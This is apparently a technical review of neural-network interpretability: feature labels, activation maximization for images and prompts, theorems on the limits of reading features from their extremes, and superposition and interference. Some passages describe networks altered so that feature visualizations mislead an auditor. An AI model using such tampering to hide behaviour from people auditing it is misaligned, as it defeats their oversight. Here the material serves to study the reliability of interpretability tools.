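# Optimized inputs that activate interpretable features without the labelled concept

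## Feature labels and the search for inputs that activate a feature

A neural network turns an input like a photograph or a sentence into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and computes its answer from them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They often pick one number, collect the inputs that make it large, and label it with a short description of what those inputs have in common, such as "dog face", "legal clauses" or "days of the week". Other people then rely on the label to explain the network's answers or to check the network for something they don't want in it.

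A feature's label can fit one kind of input and fail for another. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a number inside an image classifier is high for photographs of feathers and low for photographs of donuts, which suggests the label "feather". But when a computer starts from random noise and builds an image that makes the number as large as possible, the result is a donut. Someone could rig a network to behave this way by adding a few units that tell photographs from synthetic images and switch the response accordingly. In their experiments, Geirhos and colleagues shuffled the synthetic images for a whole layer of the image classifier Inception-V1 and made others show the Mona Lisa. The network still classified photographs about as well as before.

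The label "feather" is correct for photographs. Whether the donut is evidence against it depends on which inputs the label has to cover and on how far results from a deliberately manipulated network apply to an ordinary one.

### Units, features and latents

A unit is a single neuron, or a single channel of a convolutional network (one filter that slides over the whole image). For each input or position, it outputs one number, its activation. Units are easy to identify but often hard to label. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a unit of GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1) that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of label-writing methods, attributes such mixtures to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading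 each concept over several neurons. Each neuron therefore helps represent several concepts.

For that reason researchers also label directions, meaning weighted combinations of units. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, give the general definition. Write $g(x)$ for the list of activations that input $x$ produces in some layer, and $v$ for a list of weights of the same length. The feature is then

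$$f(x) = v \cdot g(x),$$

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If two units have activations 5 and 10 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the feature's value is 11. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Activations of 0 and 13.75 would also give 11, so a large value leaves open what the individual units are doing.

Somebody has to choose $v$. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a whole dictionary of directions from data. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as two steps, where $h$ is the list of activations that a language model produces in one layer:

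$$z = \phi(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and the function $\phi$ sets most of its entries to zero. Common choices of $\phi$ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries. The decoder then uses the remaining entries to compute $\hat{h}$, an approximation of $h$. Training favors accurate approximations that use few nonzero entries.

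Each entry of $z$ is a latent. With ReLU, latent $i$ has activation $z_i = \max(0,\, w_i \cdot h + b_i)$, where $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{enc}$ and $b_i$ is the matching entry of $b_{enc}$. So a latent is a feature of the form above with a threshold, and it activates only when $w_i \cdot h$ exceeds $-b_i$. Since the dictionary has more directions than the layer has dimensions, the directions can't all be orthogonal, and an input with a strong component along one of them also has small components along others. This overlap, called interference, is one way a latent can activate without its concept.

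### Where labels come from

The oldest method is to run a dataset through the network and look at the natural examples with the highest activation. It is simple, but it leaves much of the interpretation to the viewer. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that it is unclear how many examples to keep or how to combine them, and that it is hard to see which part of an image caused the activation.

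A feature visualization, which is an image built by optimization, can help with that last problem, though it has problems of its own. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose optimized image shows two eyes and downward curves, so "top of a dog's head" seems a fair label. They then optimized for several images that differed from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all of them showed fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that the unit responds to fur, and they included a spoon with roughly the color and texture of dog fur.

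Language models now write most feature labels because there are too many features for people to label. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023) used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for every neuron in GPT-2. SAEs can have millions of latents, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source pipeline for labelling them. Usually, an explainer model reads text excerpts that activate the feature and proposes a label. A second model then uses the label to predict the feature's activations on other excerpts, and the label scores well if the predictions match the real activations.

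A current example is the pipeline in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which gives the explainer up to ten top-activating excerpts plus five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. The weaker excerpts help prevent labels that fit only the strongest activations. Two language models write labels and test each other's, partly on excerpts that leave the latent inactive but activate one with a similar direction, a harder test than random text. All the excerpts are natural text, so a label can score highly without being tested on an optimized input.

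Few single neurons have labels with high scores. Feldhus and Kopf put the number of GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8 at about 1,000 out of 307,200. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts it at about 1,700. Both counts are well under one percent of the neurons.

### A label as two predictions

Huang and colleagues interpret a label strictly, to mean that the neuron activates on every string that fits the label and on no others. Either part of this can be false without the other. An input that activates the feature without containing the concept is a false positive, and an input that contains the concept without activating the feature is a false negative. Precision is the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the feature.

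Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, have a small example that shows why both matter. Take six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit activates on the dogs and the cat and on nothing else. Four candidate labels then come out like this:

| Label | Activating images | Images with the concept | Both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
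| dog | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 |
| cat | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

If the activating images show two dogs and a cat, the label "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. Inspecting top examples measures only precision, so it can't catch a label that is too broad. Measuring only recall would miss a label that is too narrow, since "dog" and "cat" would both score perfectly.

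Both papers swap the names "precision" and "recall" relative to the table, because they treat the label as a predictor of the activation. In the table's terms, Huang and colleagues found a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.64 for 300 neuron labels drawn from those that had scored at least 0.8. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

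A label can score so well and be wrong so often, they explain, because of how the excerpts are sampled. For example, a neuron might activate only on "2000" but have the label "2000 and 2001". The label is scored on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about one in 2,000. The label will almost certainly get a perfect score, although the neuron does not activate on half of what the label covers.

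SAE latents have the same problem, to a lesser degree. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 activating excerpts for a latent, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the latent. This measures recall without needing a written label. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of new texts that had failed to activate their latents as indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83% for genuine activating text, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures.

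A label's precision and recall also depend on the threshold for counting the feature as active. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, studied a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Almost everything that activates it above 5 is a phrase of this kind, but many unrelated prompts activate it at lower levels.

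Precision and recall also depend on the set of inputs. If the six animal images are joined by an optimized image that activates the unit but shows no pet, the precision of "pet" falls from 1 to 3/4, while its recall stays at 1. It is unclear whether the optimized image should count as much as a photograph, since photographs occur in the world with some frequency and this image appears because somebody searched for it.

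### Searching for an image

In 2009 researchers could already display what a first-layer unit computes, since its weights apply directly to pixels and form a picture themselves. Deeper units had no such picture. Erhan and colleagues wanted one for any unit in any layer, and reasoned that the pattern with the highest activation might be a "good first-order representation" of what the unit does. They called the search activation maximization, a name that now also covers searches through a dataset, and stated it as

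$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed, and $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$. The condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without it, scaling up the whole image could raise the activation without any change in the pattern.

The procedure, gradient ascent, starts with an image of random pixel values. It computes the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. It then moves all the pixels a small step in that direction, rescales the image to the allowed size, and repeats until the activation stops rising. Erhan and colleagues did this on networks that had learned from handwritten digits and from patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. Starting from nine different random images, they mostly arrived at roughly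 the same pattern, which surprised them because nothing guarantees that a unit's activation has a single peak. The result encouraged the idea that the peak characterizes the unit. However, they tested only small networks and searches that started from noise, and the result doesn't rule out other inputs that also activate the unit strongly.

Olah and colleagues report that, on a large photograph classifier, optimizing an image only to activate a unit produces images full of noise and fine repeating patterns, even though the unit responds to them strongly. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them. They think the patterns come partly from layers that skip or pool neighboring pixels, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Two additions to the method remove most of the noise.

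With a Fourier parameterization, the search adjusts the strengths of waves that add up to the image, rather than adjusting pixels. Broad waves produce large areas of light and dark, and fine waves produce detail. Olah and colleagues scale the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and also remove the correlation between color channels. Each step of the search then changes broad shapes more readily than speckle. The local maxima stay the same, but the search may reach a different one. Olah and colleagues were not sure whether the change only speeds up the search or also affects which maximum it reaches.

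The other addition is random jitter. Before each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Speckle that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid loses its effect when the image moves. An eye or a curve keeps it. With $q$ for the wave strengths, $\eta$ for the function that turns them into pixels, $r$ for the random transformation and $\epsilon$ for the step size, Bareeva and colleagues write one step as

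$$q^{(i+1)} = q^{(i)} + \epsilon\, \nabla_q f(r(\eta(q^{(i)}))).$$

Olah and colleagues took 2,560 such steps per image. The pictures are far easier to read, partly because of the method used to make them. An unconstrained search produces adversarial noise, while a very strongly constrained one amounts to picking photographs from a dataset, along with all their accidental correlations. If a learned image generator supplies the constraint, it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

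In "Feature Visualization" (2017), Olah and his colleagues aimed further than the 2009 work. They hoped optimization would separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs, and so show what a network is "really looking for". But they warned in their conclusion that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." They expected it to work in combination with other tools, and they had already needed photographs to settle the label in their dog-fur example.

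### Searching for a prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens can't be adjusted gradually the way a pixel's brightness can, because no token lies one percent of the way from "dog" to "cat". Earlier researchers tried optimizing the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, then rounding each vector to the nearest real token. Thompson and colleagues write that this rounding could leave a prompt with low activation, and that a method that treats each token as a blend of many tokens failed on the language model BERT.

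Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which comes from research on prompts that provoke objectionable output, keeps to real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. The trick lies in how the model looks up a token's vector. Looking up row $i$ of the embedding matrix $W_E$ gives the same result as multiplying $W_E$ by a one-hot vector $e_i$, a list with 1 in place $i$ and 0 everywhere else. A lookup has no gradient; a multiplication does. One backward pass through the model therefore gives a number for every vocabulary token at every position, an estimate of how much the activation would rise if that token stood there. The search then runs as follows:

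1. Start with a prompt, either random or supplied by the user.
2. Run the model on it, read off the feature's activation and compute the gradient for the one-hot vectors.
3. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most promising gradients.
4. Make a batch of candidates, each with one token swapped, at a random position, for a token from the shortlist.
5. Run the model on every candidate, keep the one with the highest real activation, and return to step 2.

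Thompson and colleagues used 12-token prompts and $k = 512$, so each prompt had 6,144 shortlisted swaps, and they tried 32 per round. Their own algorithm adds a penalty for text that reads badly and works on several prompts at once. With one prompt and no penalty, it reduces to GCG.

The search is much less reliable than the equivalent search for images, because a gradient describes tiny changes and swapping a token is a large one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested how well the gradient estimate works on SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among the shortlisted swaps that raised the activation, tokens with better gradients were barely more common than tokens with worse ones, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The search also gets stuck when a prompt needs two simultaneous changes and no single swap helps. Runs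 from the same starting prompt ended at activations that differed by a median of 20% of the highest activation in the dataset. Some latents activate on one particular token and little else, so the search has almost no guidance until it happens to try that token. If GCG finds no strong false positive for a latent, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Activations differ in scale between latents, so Cardoso and colleagues report an activation ratio, which is the optimized prompt's activation divided by the highest activation found in a dataset. If the optimized prompt reaches 12 and the best natural example reaches 10, the ratio is 1.2. The optimized prompts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words.

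A gibberish prompt with a high ratio counts as a false positive only if someone reads it and decides that the labelled concept is absent. This can be hard to decide when the text barely means anything. Thompson and colleagues found that "ie for example" strongly activates their example-phrase neuron. The phrase is unnatural, but it plainly contains the concept.

### What the researcher changed

Counterexamples to labels arise in three situations, which support different conclusions. In the first, which covers the searches just described, the researcher optimizes the input and leaves the network unchanged. Li and colleagues limit the change to replacing or appending a single token, and they use a form of GCG to find a token that switches a chosen latent on or off. The false positives they find occur in the real, trained model, but the inputs are artificial, and it is an open question whether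 such inputs would occur without an adversary.

The feather unit with its donut and the images of Bareeva and colleagues both come from altered networks. Bareeva and colleagues retrain the existing weights, without adding units, so that optimization from noise produces a picture they chose while activations on ordinary images stay nearly the same. Such work proves that a feature's optimized image can fail to match what the feature responds to in photographs, which matters to an auditor who receives a network from someone with something to hide. It doesn't estimate how often this mismatch occurs in networks that nobody has tampered with.

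Sometimes ordinary data contradicts a label, with no change to the network or the input. The neuron that activated on "Philadelphia" is one example. Huang and colleagues looked for false positives by running a large corpus through the model and recording the sentences that activated the neuron. A label for natural text has to account for such sentences, so nobody can dismiss them as artifacts of optimization. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma and Liang, 2026) is a less clear case, because it left the network unchanged but used inputs made for the purpose. Ma and Liang studied latents that look like detectors of reasoning. They activated many of them by inserting a few associated tokens into text that contains no reasoning, and for the others they used a language model to write non-reasoning text intended to activate the latent.

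## Mathematical limits on reading a feature from its strongest inputs

Feature visualizations and lists of top examples both show the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. Anyone who labels the feature from them is guessing how it behaves on other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues prove theorems about how wrong this guess can be. Their main argument assumes only that a feature is a function that outputs one number, so it does not depend on images or neurons.

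### Predicting a function from its extremes

Take an image with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and scale a unit's activation to the same range. The unit is then a function $f$ from $[0,1]^d$ to $[0,1]$. Geirhos and colleagues assume that the search for extreme inputs always succeeds, and they write its result as

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max}),$$

which lists the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, followed by those two activations. Real searches sometimes stop at a lower peak, so the assumption favors feature visualization.

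A decoder $D$ is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction for every other input. It could be a formula, or a person who studies the two pictures and uses everything they know about dogs. The theorems cover every possible decoder and measure its error at the input where its prediction is worst, written $\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty$.

One very lazy decoder always works to some extent. Every activation lies between the minimum and the maximum, so someone who always answers with the midpoint is never off by more than half the range. This is Proposition 1: some decoder $D$ achieves, for every $f$,

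$$\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The midpoint decoder ignores both pictures. If the pictures are informative, a better decoder ought to beat it.

To see why that can fail, consider an image with a single pixel, black at 0 and white at 1, and two units that look at it. The activation of the steady unit equals the brightness, $f(x) = x$. The late unit hardly responds until the pixel is almost white:

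$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x/99 & \text{for } x \le 0.99,\\ 0.01 + 99\,(x - 0.99) & \text{for } x > 0.99. \end{cases}$$

Both units have their minimum of 0 at black and their maximum of 1 at white, so a viewer sees the same two images and the same two activations for each. But at brightness 0.9, the steady unit has activation 0.9 and the late unit about 0.009, and their averages across all brightness levels are 0.5 and 0.01. "Bright pixel" is a fair label for the steady unit, but most bright pixels barely activate the late unit, which exceeds half its maximum on only about one brightness level in 200.

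A decoder receives the same information about both units, so it must give the same estimate for both. At brightness 0.99 their activations are 0.99 and 0.01, so any estimate is off by at least 0.49 for one of them. Always estimating 0.5 gives a worst-case error only slightly larger than that.

Theorem 1 generalizes the example to several classes of function, including neural networks. For every decoder $D$ and every function $f$ in the class, the class also contains a function $f'$ with the same extremes, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which

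$$\|f' - D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

So no decoder can guarantee a smaller error than the one that ignores the pictures. The proof uses a more extreme pair than the steady and late units. One function stays at the minimum until halfway between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ and only then climbs, while its partner has already reached the maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At that point they differ by the full range, and a single prediction must miss one of them by at least half of it. (The flat stretches give these functions many tied extremes. A slight slope breaks the ties and lowers the bound by as little as one likes.)

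Theorem 2 sets an easier task. The decoder only has to tell whether $f(x)$ is nearer the maximum or the minimum, that is, whether it lies above the midpoint $m$. For the same classes, and for convex functions too, every decoder and every non-constant $f$ again have an $f'$ with the same extremes on which the decoder is wrong somewhere:

$$\|\mathbf{1}_{f' > m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f')) > m}\|_\infty \ge \mathbf{1}_{f_{\max} \ne f_{\min}}.$$

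Here $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in its subscript holds and 0 otherwise, so the left-hand side is 1 if the decoder chooses the wrong side for even one input. At brightness 0.9, the steady unit is above 0.5 and the late unit is below it, so any yes-or-no answer will be wrong for one of them.

### Assumptions that help and assumptions that don't

A viewer usually knows something about the function besides its extremes. Geirhos and colleagues examine whether any of a series of assumptions about the function would let the decoder succeed.

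| What the viewer knows about the function | Can a decoder predict its value? | Can a decoder tell if the value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network with the lowest possible average loss on some data | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit $L$ | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is piecewise affine (made of straight pieces) | No | No |
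| It is monotonic (never changes between rising and falling) | No | No |
| It is convex (never bends downward) | No | No |
| It is affine (one straight piece), with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that, apart from a few special cases, every function in the class has the same extremes as some function that the decoder gets wrong. No one can prove that a decoder fails on every function, because it could guess any particular one correctly by chance.

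Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help because networks can easily compute the troublesome functions. The late unit needs only two ReLUs:

$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{99}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \left(99 - \tfrac{1}{99}\right)\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.99).$$

Training doesn't rule out these awkward functions either. For any such function $f$, Geirhos and colleagues construct a dataset by drawing inputs at random and labelling each one 1 with probability $f(x)$ and 0 otherwise. A network trained perfectly on this data would compute exactly $f$. But this shows only that some dataset would produce $f$, and photographs of dogs and cars may not be that kind of dataset.

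The steady and late units are also both monotonic and convex, so assuming these properties can't separate them. Geirhos and colleagues prove a weaker bound for convex functions, an error of at least a quarter of the range. The two units already force an error of 0.49, so assuming convexity hardly helps in the worst case.

A limit on the slope is more useful if it is tight. Rising from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 requires a slope of at least 1, so a viewer who knows that $L = 1$ can conclude that the function is the straight line. This rules out the late unit, which has a slope of 99 near white. Once $L$ reaches 2, however, the pair of functions from the proof satisfies the limit and the full bound applies again. The general condition for the full bound is $2(f_{\max} - f_{\min}) \le L\,|x_{\max} - x_{\min}|$. Image classifiers probably satisfy this condition, since adversarial examples exist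 because a network's output can change a great deal over a tiny distance.

If a unit is an affine function of one input, its maximum and minimum determine it completely, because two points determine a line, but with two pixels they may not. Suppose the maximum is at "left pixel white, right pixel black" and the minimum is at the reverse. A unit that measures only how bright the left pixel is has these extremes, and so does one that measures only how dark the right pixel is. When both pixels are white, however, the first unit is at its maximum and the second is at its minimum. A viewer who sees only the extremes can't tell which pixel the label should name. Likewise, someone who sees fur and eyes in an optimized image can't tell which of them the unit responds to.

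This ambiguity comes partly from limiting each pixel to values between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularizing the search could remove it for affine functions. Erhan and colleagues' 2009 condition, which fixes the input's overall size at $\|x\| = \rho$, does so. A unit that computes $w \cdot x + b$ then has its maximum at $\rho w / \|w\|$, so the optimized image is a scaled picture of the weights, and the two extreme activations, $b \pm \rho\|w\|$, determine $b$ and $\|w\|$. Activation maximization is therefore fully reliable for a linear unit in the first layer, where researchers could already look at the weights directly. The guarantee doesn't extend to deeper units, which aren't linear.

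### What a worst-case result leaves open

The theorems rule out a guarantee that a viewer will read a unit correctly from its strongest inputs, but they don't give the share of units in a trained network that a viewer would misread. That share could be large or close to zero. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce. They leave open how often it does, because answering that would require knowing which functions a network tends to learn from realistic data, and learning theory is far from that.

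In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2021), participants saw visualizations of a unit and then picked which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did better than chance, although the task was fairly easy because one photograph produced extremely high activation and the other extremely low. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with Theorem 2, because for each function that a person reads correctly, that person would misread another function with the same visualizations. Successes and failures therefore offset each other across all possible functions. But a trained network contains only some of these functions, and the experiment is some evidence that its units are easier to interpret than the worst case, at least near the ends of their activation range.

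The theorems also assume that the viewer sees only the extremes. One measurement at brightness 0.9 would distinguish the steady unit from the late one. Labelling pipelines that include weaker excerpts, or that test a label on new text, have such measurements. Looking at more top examples helps less because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently right beside them.

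Testing a label on randomly chosen inputs gives evidence about its failure rate without any assumption about slopes or straight pieces. Suppose a label is correct for all 300 photographs drawn at random from some population. If it were wrong for 1% of that population, the probability of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the true failure rate is probably below 1%. This estimate applies only to that population, which doesn't include optimized images, so a label can pass the test and still fail at the feature's peak.

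### How unrelated features add up

The theorems don't explain why a trained network would have strong inputs that lack the labelled concept. Interference can. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe a layer's activations $h$ as a sum of directions $v_i$ of length 1, each multiplied by the amount $a_i$ of the matching concept in the input. Reading out concept $j$ then gives

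$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The term $a_j$ is the concept's contribution. The sum is interference from the other active directions, and it is zero only if those directions are at right angles to $v_j$ or their contributions cancel.

Suppose the labelled concept usually contributes 2 to the read-out when it is present. An input without the concept could instead contain 30 unrelated features, each active at 1 and overlapping the read-out by 0.1. Together they contribute $30 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 3.0$, more than the concept does. If the feature is a latent with a threshold of 1, the concept alone gives it an activation of $2 - 1 = 1$, and the unrelated features give it $3 - 1 = 2$. If the highest activation in the dataset is also 1, the input has an activation ratio of 2. Cardoso and colleagues measured such ratios for real latents.

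Ordinary inputs rarely do this. Most features are inactive at any one time, and three unrelated features would contribute only 0.3, well below the threshold. Overlaps can also be negative. If the 30 overlaps had random signs, their total would typically be around $0.1 \times \sqrt{30} \approx 0.55$, either positive or negative. A search that uses the activation as its score can select only the features whose overlaps are positive.

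The example makes the search look more effective than it may be in practice, because many networks rescale their activations between layers. If the 30 directions are at right angles to one another, their sum has length $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$, compared with 2 for the concept alone. Shrinking this sum to length 2 would reduce its contribution to about 1.1, barely above the threshold. So the strength of the effect depends on how many features an input can activate at once and on what the network does with the total.

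Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain why training doesn't remove the problem. A network can learn a negative bias, which works like the threshold above, to suppress small amounts of interference. This is adequate for its training inputs, but an adversary can coordinate many small overlaps until they exceed the bias. The adversary can do it again in the next layer, using the features that the previous layer wrongly activated. Ma and Liang give another theoretical reason to expect false positives, a theorem that sparsity favors surface cues.

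### Tests on adversarial examples

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed a link between interference and adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis tested it on small networks trained to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct all 100. Such networks represent more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely active, so changing how often features are active changes the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis then altered each input slightly in the direction that most damaged the reconstruction. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs made the networks more robust and reduced superposition.

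Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. They had no way to change its superposition, so they compared versions with different amounts of training against attacks. SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Something else about robust networks might make their activations easier to reconstruct, although Gorton and Lewis couldn't think what.

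Stevinson and colleagues predicted the attacks themselves. Their small networks receive evidence for $k$ classes, compress it into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$, and use a direction $w_c$ to read out each class $c$. To make the network choose class $t$ instead of class $s$, the most efficient change to the input is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

This changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with the difference between $w_t$ and $w_s$, including classes unrelated to either. A standard gradient-based attack, which doesn't use the formula, found nearly the same changes. The cosine similarity between the attack's changes and the formula's, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the directions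 no longer overlapped and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The network's answer could then change only if a different class really had the most evidence.

They then trained vision transformers, a type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, the predicted and actual effects on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. For 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 dimensions to 100. A network without a narrow layer developed a similar pattern when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, led it to use fewer of its dimensions.

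These correlations describe the shape of an attack, not how much easier interference makes it, and a network with a correlation of 0.16 might be just as easy to fool by other means. The narrowest layer was also an unnatural choice, with accuracy of about 59% compared with 89% for the widest. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but say it may not be necessary. Both papers study small changes to existing inputs, whereas a feature visualization starts from noise and has no such limit on the size of the change. This leaves more room for overlaps to add up, but the evidence for such images is indirect.

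### Neurons that mix less than expected

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata disputes the idea that superposition causes mixed neurons and argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the famous examples. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features at the same size and on the same data. Smaller versions had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things to save space.

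The essay reports similar results for language models. Neurons in many current models can have large negative activations as well as positive ones, and Cammarata treats each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Far fewer neurons in GPT-2 XL had high-scoring labels. Cammarata attributes the difference to newer models and better tools, but having one main job is also a looser standard than having a label that predicts every activation. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

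Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Its label, generated automatically from activating text, doesn't mention the name. Some apparent false positives may therefore result from a poor label for a neuron with a coherent role.

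*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports using neurons as units of study, finding that they describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE latents do. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. That result doesn't show whether each neuron has a single function.

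If most neurons do have one job, that would weaken superposition as an explanation of mixed neurons, but it wouldn't remove interference between directions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream is the running list of activations that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Some directions in the stream must overlap because there are more of them than there are dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, which has more than 128,000 possible output tokens but a stream of only 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for those tokens can't all be at right angles. Because a neuron takes its input from the stream, even one with a clear job on ordinary text can receive a large total from many small overlaps if somebody builds an input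 for that purpose.

The audits mostly concern ordinary text and strong activations, where a label is most likely to be right. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write text based on labels describing neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be surprising if the labels for these neurons were badly wrong about what drives them. But a search that starts from a label covers only text that fits the label, and text without the concept might activate the same neurons just as strongly.

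## Optimized images in unaltered vision networks

Images suit a search that ignores the label, because a person can usually tell whether the resulting picture shows the labelled object, such as a dog. Since 2014, researchers have run many such searches on ordinary trained networks, changing only the image and not the weights. They have found many images that produce the target activations without showing a recognizable object. Determining which labels those images contradict takes more care.

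### Unrecognizable images with confident classifications

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would assign to a chosen class with near certainty. They had hoped the images would be recognizable. They mainly studied AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also used LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits.

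Most of their searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. An archive holds the best image found so far for each class. In every round, the program picks an image from the archive at random, mutates it and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the current best for any class in which it scores higher.

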